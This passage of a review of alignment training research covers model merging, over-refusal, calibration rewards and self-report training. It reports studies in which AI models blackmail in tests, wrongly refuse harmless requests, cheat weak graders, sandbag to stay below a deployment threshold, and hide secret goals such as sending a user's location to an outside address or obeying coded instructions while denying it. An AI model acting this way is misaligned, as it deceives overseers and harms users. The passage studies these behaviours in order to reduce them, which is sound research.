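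Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons works better than demonstrations alone. The results support this, but rewriting an answer can improve many things besides its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

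Training directly on the test scenarios helped less than the test scores suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included those scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training without them.

### Mixing the data or merging the models

A developer with a separate dataset for each property can train one model on a mixture of them. Alternatively, the developer can train one model per dataset and merge the weights afterwards. If $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights and $\theta_i$ the weights after training for property $i$, a simple merge is

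$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

Changing the balance then requires only new values of $w_i$, not retraining. The main difficulty is that two training runs can change a weight in opposite directions. If safety training raises a weight by 0.2 and helpfulness training lowers it by 0.2, an even merge leaves it unchanged and loses both effects. More complex methods discard some of the changes, or split each layer's changes into components and reduce the overlap between models.

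Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared three ways of mixing data with 12 existing merging methods and one of their own, called RESM. They trained two open models with DPO on ten preference datasets, then averaged the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
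| Simple average of the weights | +7.39% | +0.04% |
| Best existing merging method (TSVM) | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

TSVM was the only existing merging method that beat the best mixture on both models, so the study supports a few merging methods more than merging in general.

The average also doesn't show that most of the apparent gain in harmlessness came from a greater willingness to answer. The harmlessness score combines a test of safety on harmful requests with a test of over-refusal. On Llama, RESM raised the over-refusal score from 27.0 to 69.3, where higher means fewer refusals of harmless requests, but the score on harmful requests fell from 91.2 to 89.9.

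### What one property costs another

Yang, Jin and colleagues also trained a model on each kind of data alone, which makes side effects easier to see. The table shows the change in points on each test, where higher is better. The truthfulness column uses HaluEval-Wild, a test of made-up claims that the researchers treat as a measure of honesty.

| Model | Training data | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
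|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Honesty | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| | Harmlessness | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| | Helpfulness and harmlessness | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +31.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Honesty | −1.1 | +3.0 | +5.9 | −13.9 |
| | Harmlessness | +0.2 | −3.2 | +7.4 | −5.1 |
| | Helpfulness and harmlessness | +1.2 | −11.6 | +1.8 | +11.4 |

Changes of about a point may be noise, but the larger ones show how much the results depend on the starting model. The same helpfulness-and-harmlessness data left Llama's truthfulness almost unchanged but lowered Mistral's by 11.6 points. Honesty training made both models refuse more harmless requests. It also slightly lowered Mistral's general helpfulness, but not Llama's.

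**Honesty and helpfulness.** A model that only admits its ignorance may not help the user much. In *HonestLLM*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to be useful even when they couldn't do what the user asked. They built HoneSet, a set of 930 requests that a text-only model can't properly fulfil, in six categories. Some requests need live information, for example, and others assume something false, such as that photosynthesis can charge a phone.

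Teaching honesty and helpfulness at once worked poorly, so the researchers used DPO in two stages. The model first learned to prefer honest answers to dishonest ones. It then learned from pairs of honest answers to prefer the one with a better explanation or more useful guidance. A combined honesty-and-helpfulness score rose by 65.3% for Llama3-8b and 124.7% for Mistral-7b, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was in honesty. Some of the requests are also out of date. For example, an assistant with web access can now honestly report a YouTube channel's current subscriber count.

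**Caution and over-refusal.** A model can avoid false claims by declining to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it answered, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

Safety training can cause a similar problem if the model learns to refuse whenever it sees words or ideas that are common in harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse harmless questions the closer those questions were in meaning to such triggers. Adding harmless training examples that resembled the triggers substantially reduced over-refusal while keeping strong protection against jailbreaks. A developer who trains a model not to give children's doses for leftover tablets should therefore also include examples such as a parent asking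 for help because their child has just swallowed some.

**Accuracy and refusal.** Training on harmless questions can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, and the share of unsafe answers to one set of harmful requests rose from 0.77% to 9.23%. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, it rose only to 2.88%. The LoRA version also answered 81% of the commonsense questions correctly, against 59% for the other version, so the larger loss of safety didn't come from learning the task better.

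The researchers argue that some parts of the model contribute both to false answers and to refusals, so training that suppresses one can suppress the other. To protect refusals, they estimated the directions associated with refusing and removed that part of each training update:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g).$$

If an update were $(3, 4)$ and refusal depended only on the second number, training would apply $(3, 0)$. With this change, 0.58% of answers were unsafe and accuracy was 83%. Some of the benefit may have come from 200 harmful prompts that the researchers used in their method but not in ordinary fine-tuning. The commonsense training did not improve truthfulness on TruthfulQA, so it isn't evidence that gains in truthfulness weaken refusal. The researchers' direct evidence for that claim comes from steering.

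**Safety and reasoning.** *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, the tax is 6 points, and if it rises, there is no tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) added safety training after a model had learned to reason, and scores on three reasoning benchmarks fell significantly. Training on direct refusals restored safety better than training on SafeChain, a dataset with written-out reasoning, but it also lowered reasoning accuracy more.

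OpenAI's results look much better, partly because its methods train the model to reason about safety instead of imitating short refusals. But Yuan and colleagues tested helpfulness on safety-related prompts, while *Safety Tax* tested reasoning on problems unrelated to safety, so both findings could be true of the same model.

Several methods try to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, and another method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. Model merging may also help. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging worked best in an earlier comparison of remedies for the wider drawbacks of RLHF, although a slight loss remained.

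## Training a model to judge and state its own uncertainty

A model can learn to say how sure it is, as well as when to decline to answer. Most tests and many training rewards discourage models from admitting uncertainty by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets 6 right and scores 76. It ranks higher, although it gave 24 false answers.

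*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that when a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, declining to answer is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up claims.

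A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Let $t$ be how confident a model should be before it answers. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. A model that is 70% sure expects $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ and should decline. Under this rule the model that never guessed still scores 70, while the one that guessed falls from 76 to 4.

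The right threshold depends on the use. A parent asking about medicine might want $t = 0.9$, which makes the penalty 9 points, while someone doing a pub quiz would want a guess every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can adapt and do best under both low and high penalties. With a hidden threshold, a model that guesses freely scores best when the penalty is low, and a more cautious one does when it is high. The paper also recommends adding these penalties to mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test won't change much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

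Grading is only part of the explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that predicting the next word already creates pressure toward false statements. The 2025 paper analyzes this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. With enough training text, a calibrated model that has only been pretrained will have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of training statements about them that appear only once. For example, if a fifth of the birthday statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

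Further training could teach the model to decline those questions by building on the model's existing calibration. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct. Models often lose this calibration in later training.

The argument about grading identifies an incentive to guess but doesn't measure how much guessing that incentive causes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Artificial Analysis's tests also found that current models guess at very different rates, so developers can evidently avoid much of the guessing, though the rates don't show how.

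### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so it creates the same incentive to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. With $o = 1$ for a correct answer and $o = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

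$$R = o - (q - o)^2.$$

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so sacrificing accuracy for calibration doesn't increase the reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, and 0.24 if it states 95%.

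Other reward designs can favor wrong answers. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, causes a similar problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would then earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

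The Brier reward trains a model to mark its guesses as uncertain, so users can decide how much confidence they need before relying on an answer. It doesn't stop the model from guessing, since $p^2$ is never negative.

Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had only been pretrained. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

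| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

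Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on the other sets, as expected from the guessing argument. The resulting model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time. With the calibration reward, the figure was 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the other sets.

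The calibrated model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the calibrated model to skip the analysis raised its error only from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its average answer from 249 tokens to 113.

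Before training one variant on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the lowest calibration error, but it answered 43.8% of questions on other subjects correctly, compared with 50.9% without the extra step. Even the best-calibrated model in the table had a calibration error of about 21 points on unfamiliar questions, and models trained with this method could still express high confidence in two contradictory answers to the same question.

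### When a faithful report is still wrong

The Brier reward targets factual calibration, which compares stated confidence with accuracy, rather than faithful calibration, which compares it with the model's internal confidence. A model that assigns 60% confidence to each of ten answers and gets six right has perfect factual calibration. But if, each time the questions were repeated, it kept the same five answers and changed the other five, 60% would misstate its internal confidence in all ten.

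Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. If 18 of 20 further samples support a claim, they put the model's confidence in it at 0.9. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a computer scientist's PhD dissertation, the chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The differences between them showed that it had no settled answer. This method measures consistency, so a model that reliably repeats the parent's mistake about antibiotics would count as highly confident. If that model said "I'm sure", it would be reporting its confidence honestly, but the answer would not help the child.

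Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured the difference between the two kinds of calibration. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question several times and recorded how often its answers agreed. They trained one version of the model to state this rate of agreement, and another to state the accuracy they had observed at that rate. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the second version learned to say 60%.

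The version that learned to report raw agreement had a calibration error of 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, against 0.05 for the version with corrected targets. On grade-school mathematics the errors were 0.37 and 0.04. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself more often than it was right, so faithfully reporting that agreement gave users overconfident estimates.

Methods for improving factual calibration can reduce faithfulness. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) combined three such methods with an instruction to express uncertainty. On questions about obscure people and works, one method cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13, and another to 0.21. The third, temperature scaling, raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others.

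Training a model for factual calibration does not guarantee faithful calibration, or vice versa. A parent deciding whether to rely on an answer needs factual calibration, because the model's confidence matters only if it predicts whether the answer is right. A developer checking whether a model conceals its doubts needs faithful calibration.

### Prompting a model to hedge faithfully

The faithfulness score compares how decisively a model words each claim with its internal confidence, measured by how consistently its repeated answers support the claim. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is one minus the gap between them. If a model writes "this is certainly the author" but only 40% of its repeated answers support the claim, it scores 0.4. The overall score gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence, so a model whose confidence is usually high can't score well just by always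 using decisive wording. A model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence scores about 0.5.

Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. When the models had no instructions about uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, because they often sounded certain even when their repeated answers disagreed. Asking them to express uncertainty helped, but the wording of the request made little consistent difference.

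The researchers' own method, MetaFaith, uses a system prompt that tells the model it has high "metacognitive sensitivity" and gives examples of hedged language. Another model writes these prompts from a template, and the method requires no retraining. On the questions about obscure people and works, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with MetaFaith. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

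Much of this improvement came from the examples of hedging rather than the language about metacognition. With the examples alone, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B both scored 0.68 to 0.69. The examples accounted for about half the gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash and most of it for the other three models in this comparison. The remaining gain suggests that telling a model it has good self-awareness helps, but it doesn't show that the model has any. The model may just hedge more on questions that look hard.

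### Training with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, went further and trained models to predict how faithful their own confidence statements were. For each training question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 answers and gives a confidence from 0 to 1 after every sentence.
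2. A second model checks how consistently the sampled answers support each sentence, which gives an estimate of internal confidence.
3. The reward is mainly for matching stated to internal confidence, with smaller amounts for accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting.
4. The model rereads its answer and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence.
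5. The training program calculates the actual score, which is the share of sentences where the two are less than 0.10 apart.
6. Answers with above-average faithfulness get extra weight in training, and the more accurate the model's prediction was, the more weight they get.

The accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens an answer in proportion to its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the average for the group. Write $f - \bar f$ for the part of the advantage that comes from faithfulness. Metacognitive feedback changes that part to

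$$(f - \bar f)(1 + Z) \quad \text{if } f > \bar f,$$

and leaves it alone otherwise.

Suppose an answer has two sentences. The model states a confidence of 0.95 for the first, where its internal confidence is 0.9, and 0.8 for the second, where it is 0.4. Only the first stated confidence is close enough to the internal one, so the actual score is 0.5. If the model predicted a score of 0.9, it was off by 0.4, so $Z = 1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. An above-average margin of 0.2 then becomes $0.2 \times (1 + 0.84) = 0.368$, compared with 0.4 for a perfect prediction.

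After this training, a separate model can turn the numbers into words, using phrases that people have rated for how confident they sound, so a developer can change the style of hedging without repeating the training. The table gives average results over ten sets of questions. A lower Brier score is better. Here, the score compares internal rather than stated confidence with accuracy.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B Brier score | Qwen3-8B faithfulness | Qwen3-8B Brier score |
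|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Both trained models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which are much larger and were given a metacognitive prompt, but have since been superseded. Training raised accuracy from 31% to 41% on Llama and from 55% to 57% on Qwen, while the MetaFaith prompt lowered it by 3 and 4 points, respectively.

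The largest reported improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, 63%, comes from Qwen, where metacognitive feedback scored 0.83 and ordinary training scored 0.51. Ordinary training generalized badly on Qwen, scoring 0.75 on the kind of question used in training but 0.20 on a test of hallucination detection. The researchers also report that ordinary training often made models produce gibberish, which metacognitive feedback largely prevented. On Llama, where ordinary training worked, metacognitive feedback had an advantage of 9% but a worse Brier score, at 0.26 against 0.20 (lower is better). It made Llama report its internal confidence more faithfully, but that confidence predicted less accurately whether the model was right.

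Some of the gain over the original models came from fine-tuning each model, before reinforcement learning, on examples labeled with internal confidence. On Llama, this step alone raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.72. The examples came from all ten tasks used in the evaluation, so the models had seen every kind of test question before reinforcement learning, which used only one task. Still, some of the generalization is real, because metacognitive feedback raised Qwen's faithfulness from 0.54 to 0.70 without the fine-tuning step or any special selection of training data.

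It is less clear that the improvement comes from the model judging itself accurately. Even a prediction that is wrong by 0.4 reduces an answer's weight by only 8%, so in practice the formula roughly doubles the weight of most above-average answers. Removing the 1 from $1 + Z$, so that only the accuracy of the prediction affected the weight, gave a faithfulness of 0.69 on Llama, below the 0.77 from ordinary training. Replacing the 1 with a 2 gave 0.76, so more weight isn't always better. Training with a fixed multiplier of 2 would show how much the self-judgments contribute.

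A model could also earn the faithfulness reward without becoming more candid. Internal confidence depends on the model's repeated answers, so a model that learned to always give the same answer with 100% stated confidence would be perfectly faithful, even if the answer was wrong. The smaller rewards for accuracy and factual calibration discourage this. The trained models also got 0.82 and 0.81 on an older version of the faithfulness score, which penalizes a narrow range of internal confidence, so they probably did not take this shortcut.

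### Letting the model choose its training examples

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also used the models' self-judgments to select the training data. Each model answered the available questions, hedging where it was unsure, and rated from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers then trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

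In a comparison on Llama with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on only the highest-rated examples made the model overconfident when its internal confidence was low, while training on only the lowest-rated ones made it underconfident when its internal confidence was high. Training on a mixture of the two reduced both errors.

With metacognitive feedback, this selection gave Qwen a faithfulness score of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for random examples and 0.72 for examples on which its calibration was measurably poor. The effect on accuracy is unclear because the paper reports Qwen's accuracy with random examples as 23% in one place and 53% in another.

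### Does the skill carry over?

If training taught a model a general ability to judge its own knowledge, the ability should work on new subjects and in new forms. Steyvers and colleagues tested both. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on academic questions, grade-school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). One version learned to state a confidence for each answer. Another learned to compare two questions and choose the one it was more likely to get right. A third learned both. The table gives the calibration error when each version stated its confidence in a single answer:

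| What the model learned | Misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Stating confidence | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Comparing questions | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Learning to state confidence made the model's confidence estimates more accurate in medicine and law, but the improvement was much smaller than on the subjects used in training, where errors fell from between 0.41 and 0.75 to 0.08 or less. On questions about misconceptions, the error nearly doubled, even though the model got better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The parent with the leftover antibiotics most needs a warning when a misconception is involved, so a developer should not assume that confidence training on trivia will provide one.

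The skill transferred even less well to a different form of judgment. Learning to compare questions did not improve stated confidence on average, and learning to state confidence did not consistently improve comparisons. A person who knew that one answer was 90% likely to be right and another 50% could easily say which was more likely to be right, but the models seem to have learned the two tasks as separate skills.

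Training GPT-4.1-mini both to state its confidence and to compare questions produced broader improvements. Llama-3.1-70B also stated its confidence better after joint training, but it was slightly worse at comparing questions than a version trained only for that. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that developers should train and test every form of confidence judgment they intend to use.

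### Harm, bias and deception

These studies tested models on questions about trivia, science, mathematics, medicine, law and similar subjects. None measured harm avoidance, bias or willingness to deceive, so they can't show whether confidence training affects any of these.

There is little reason to expect that training a model to state its uncertainty will automatically make it better at avoiding harm. A model that gave the parent a dose and said it was 70% sure could be perfectly calibrated and still endanger the child. The training could also have unwanted effects. The honesty training that Yang, Jin and colleagues tested made models refuse more harmless requests, and Kini and colleagues found that training models to reason changed their rates of toxic and stereotyped answers.

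It is harder to predict whether calibration training affects a model's willingness to deceive, because faithful calibration is a kind of honesty. A model that reports its doubts accurately when nothing is at stake might also do so when a client wants a reassuring press statement. But these training questions put no pressure on the models to lie, and the skill often failed to carry over even between two ways of judging confidence. Damani and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could run MASK, the test of lying under pressure, on both the version trained only for correctness and the version trained for calibration as well.

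## Training a model to report its own mistakes and rule-breaking

Self-report training teaches a model to disclose, when asked, conduct such as ignoring an instruction or cheating on a test to produce an answer. Readers can't learn this from the model's stated confidence, which only indicates how likely the answer is to be right.

In OpenAI's version, called "confessions", the developer sends a system message after the model answers, asking for a report on that answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). In the report, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It also judges whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. If a model had worked out an antibiotic dose for the four-year-old, an honest report would list "avoid advice that could seriously harm a child" and mark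 it as failed.

A separate reward model scores how complete and accurate the report is. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

### Why admitting a fault might pay

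Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth in a report is the easiest way to earn the reward for it. They don't assume that the judge of the reports is hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Its expected reward is then higher if it cheats than if it tries to solve the task.

A model that cheated might also fool the judge 50% of the time by denying it in the report. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can check that specific claim more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts true admissions more than 50% of the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

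For example, suppose the answer and the report are worth one point each, and the judge accepts 80% of truthful reports:

| What the model does | Average reward for the answer | Average reward for the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a genuine attempt and reports truthfully | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The argument depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If an admission cancelled the reward for the answer, cheating and admitting it would earn only 0.8, and the model would earn more by denying it. Even with separate rewards, the model earns the most by cheating and then admitting it, so this training gives it no reason to stop cheating.

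The argument fails when the judge is more likely to reject a true admission than to notice that one is missing. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues gave the example of subtle tampering that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the report as inaccurate. A full admission therefore succeeds 95% of the time, while a report that mentions only trivial faults succeeds 99.9% of the time.

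A penalty for omissions could change this, but with these figures it would have to be more than 49 times the normal reward. In reply, the OpenAI team said it was working on a heavy penalty for omissions and on giving the judge more computation than the model.

Another commenter argued that a model might learn to report whatever a human would conclude from the visible evidence. Such a report would still get the highest score when the human missed the problem, which is when developers most need the truth. Confession training is therefore more promising for blatant cheating, which is easy to prove once someone points it out, than for conduct that even a careful judge would struggle to recognize.

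### Testing the argument with a weak judge

Barak and colleagues tested the argument on a task with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, it learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that had a different number of words, and the judge became worse at spotting the failures. The model's reports became more accurate even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its failures to meet the word counts.

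This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade an answer can still be good enough to reward an honest report about it. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from confession training, because the researchers did not run the same task training without it. Sam Marks, who works on honesty at Anthropic, suspects the reports might have improved anyway as the model learned the trick. The OpenAI team expects they would have stayed about the same.

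An independent researcher reproduced the experiment on a small scale with the open model Qwen3-8B, and the model's reports also became more honest with training. However, the researcher prompted the model to write a word count after each sentence, so it didn't discover the trick on its own. The reward for reports also came from an exact word count rather than a weak judge. The reports stayed honest with a system prompt warning that failed answers would count against the model. With a system prompt instructing it to always claim full compliance, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures.

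### What training changed

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit about a fifth of its misconduct.

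In January 2026 Barak and colleagues compared a model's reports on its own behavior from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved badly, its reports after training were more likely to state that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to express uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because false admissions were already rare.

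After training, the model's reports got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that threshold. The trained model often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't say that it was trying to keep its score down. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the omission matters because a developer would respond differently to a model that can't do the work than to one that pretends it can't.

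A commenter worried that confession training might make models more open about reward hacking but less open about other misconduct. In reply, the OpenAI team agreed that reports are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it, and said more study was needed before deployment.

When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake, not because it was trying to mislead. The Qwen3-8B study found something similar in models without confession training. Telling them to number every word before reporting removed most of their false reports, which suggests they had failed to check their work rather than lied about it.

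Marks is cautious about this finding because, if the model rarely lied in its reports, confession training had little dishonesty to correct. The OpenAI team found no intentional omissions in the model from before the training either. Marks therefore thinks the training probably made reports more thorough without making the model more honest, although the team doesn't rule out some gain in honesty. Better reports are useful either way, but these tests can't show whether a model trying to hide something would confess. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its reports and check whether training on unrelated tasks makes it stop.

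### From factual errors to hidden goals

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) came closer to that test, because its model did lie when questioned. The method, self-report fine-tuning, uses ordinary supervised training instead of rewards. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, for a total of 770 short conversations. The assistant answers correctly in one version and falsely in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always answers truthfully. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

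The researchers then gave the model four long tasks. In each, the system prompt gave the model a goal besides the user's request and told it to keep that goal secret. For example, while organizing a day trip, the model had to send the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed a hidden goal in at most 1% of the conversations without one. Its F1 score was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. F1 combines the share of hidden goals the model revealed when questioned with the share of its admissions that were true.

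Getting the model to describe the goal was harder. The researchers divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. On average, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and none from the original model. Starting with a multiple-choice question helped, because the model more often refused or denied everything when the first question was open-ended. Asking whether it had done anything harmful also worked less well.

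Two further experiments help explain why training on school questions carried over to hidden goals. In one, the researchers trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the false answers in the prompt. The model then revealed no details of its goals on any task, and on two of the four tasks it admitted having a hidden goal much less often. Marks concludes that training a model to be honest improves its honesty elsewhere only if the model would otherwise have been dishonest in the training examples. GPT-4.1 could already judge school-level answers truthfully, so training on admissions alone had little dishonesty to correct. Training it to give false answers, without the admissions, cut its accuracy when asked about those answers from 99% to 72%.

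Second, the researchers used hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, removed most of the benefit. Training it to call them true, as it believed, restored much of the benefit. The method therefore seems to teach honesty rather than truthfulness. If a model believed that antibiotics cure flu, training it to call that claim false would correct its answer but teach it to say something it didn't believe.

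As a side effect of the training, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Since the order to keep the goal secret was also a system instruction, some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience instead of greater honesty. Li, Phuong and Tan think this probably contributed but wasn't the main cause.

A developer can avoid side effects on the working model by training a separate copy and using it only to answer questions about the original's transcripts. That copy still did much better than the untrained model, but it was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

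### Does the honesty last?

In those tasks the hidden goal was in the prompt. A goal that a model acquired during training might be harder to uncover, and it is also harder to test for. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, applied self-report fine-tuning to a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to obey coded instructions in the user's message and deny having done so. The test had 176 prompts with a coded instruction and 224 without:

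| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the coded instruction | 143 of 176 | 14 of 176 |
| Admitted a coded instruction that was there | 1 of 176 | 103 of 176 |
| Admitted one that wasn't there | Not reported | 62 of 224 |

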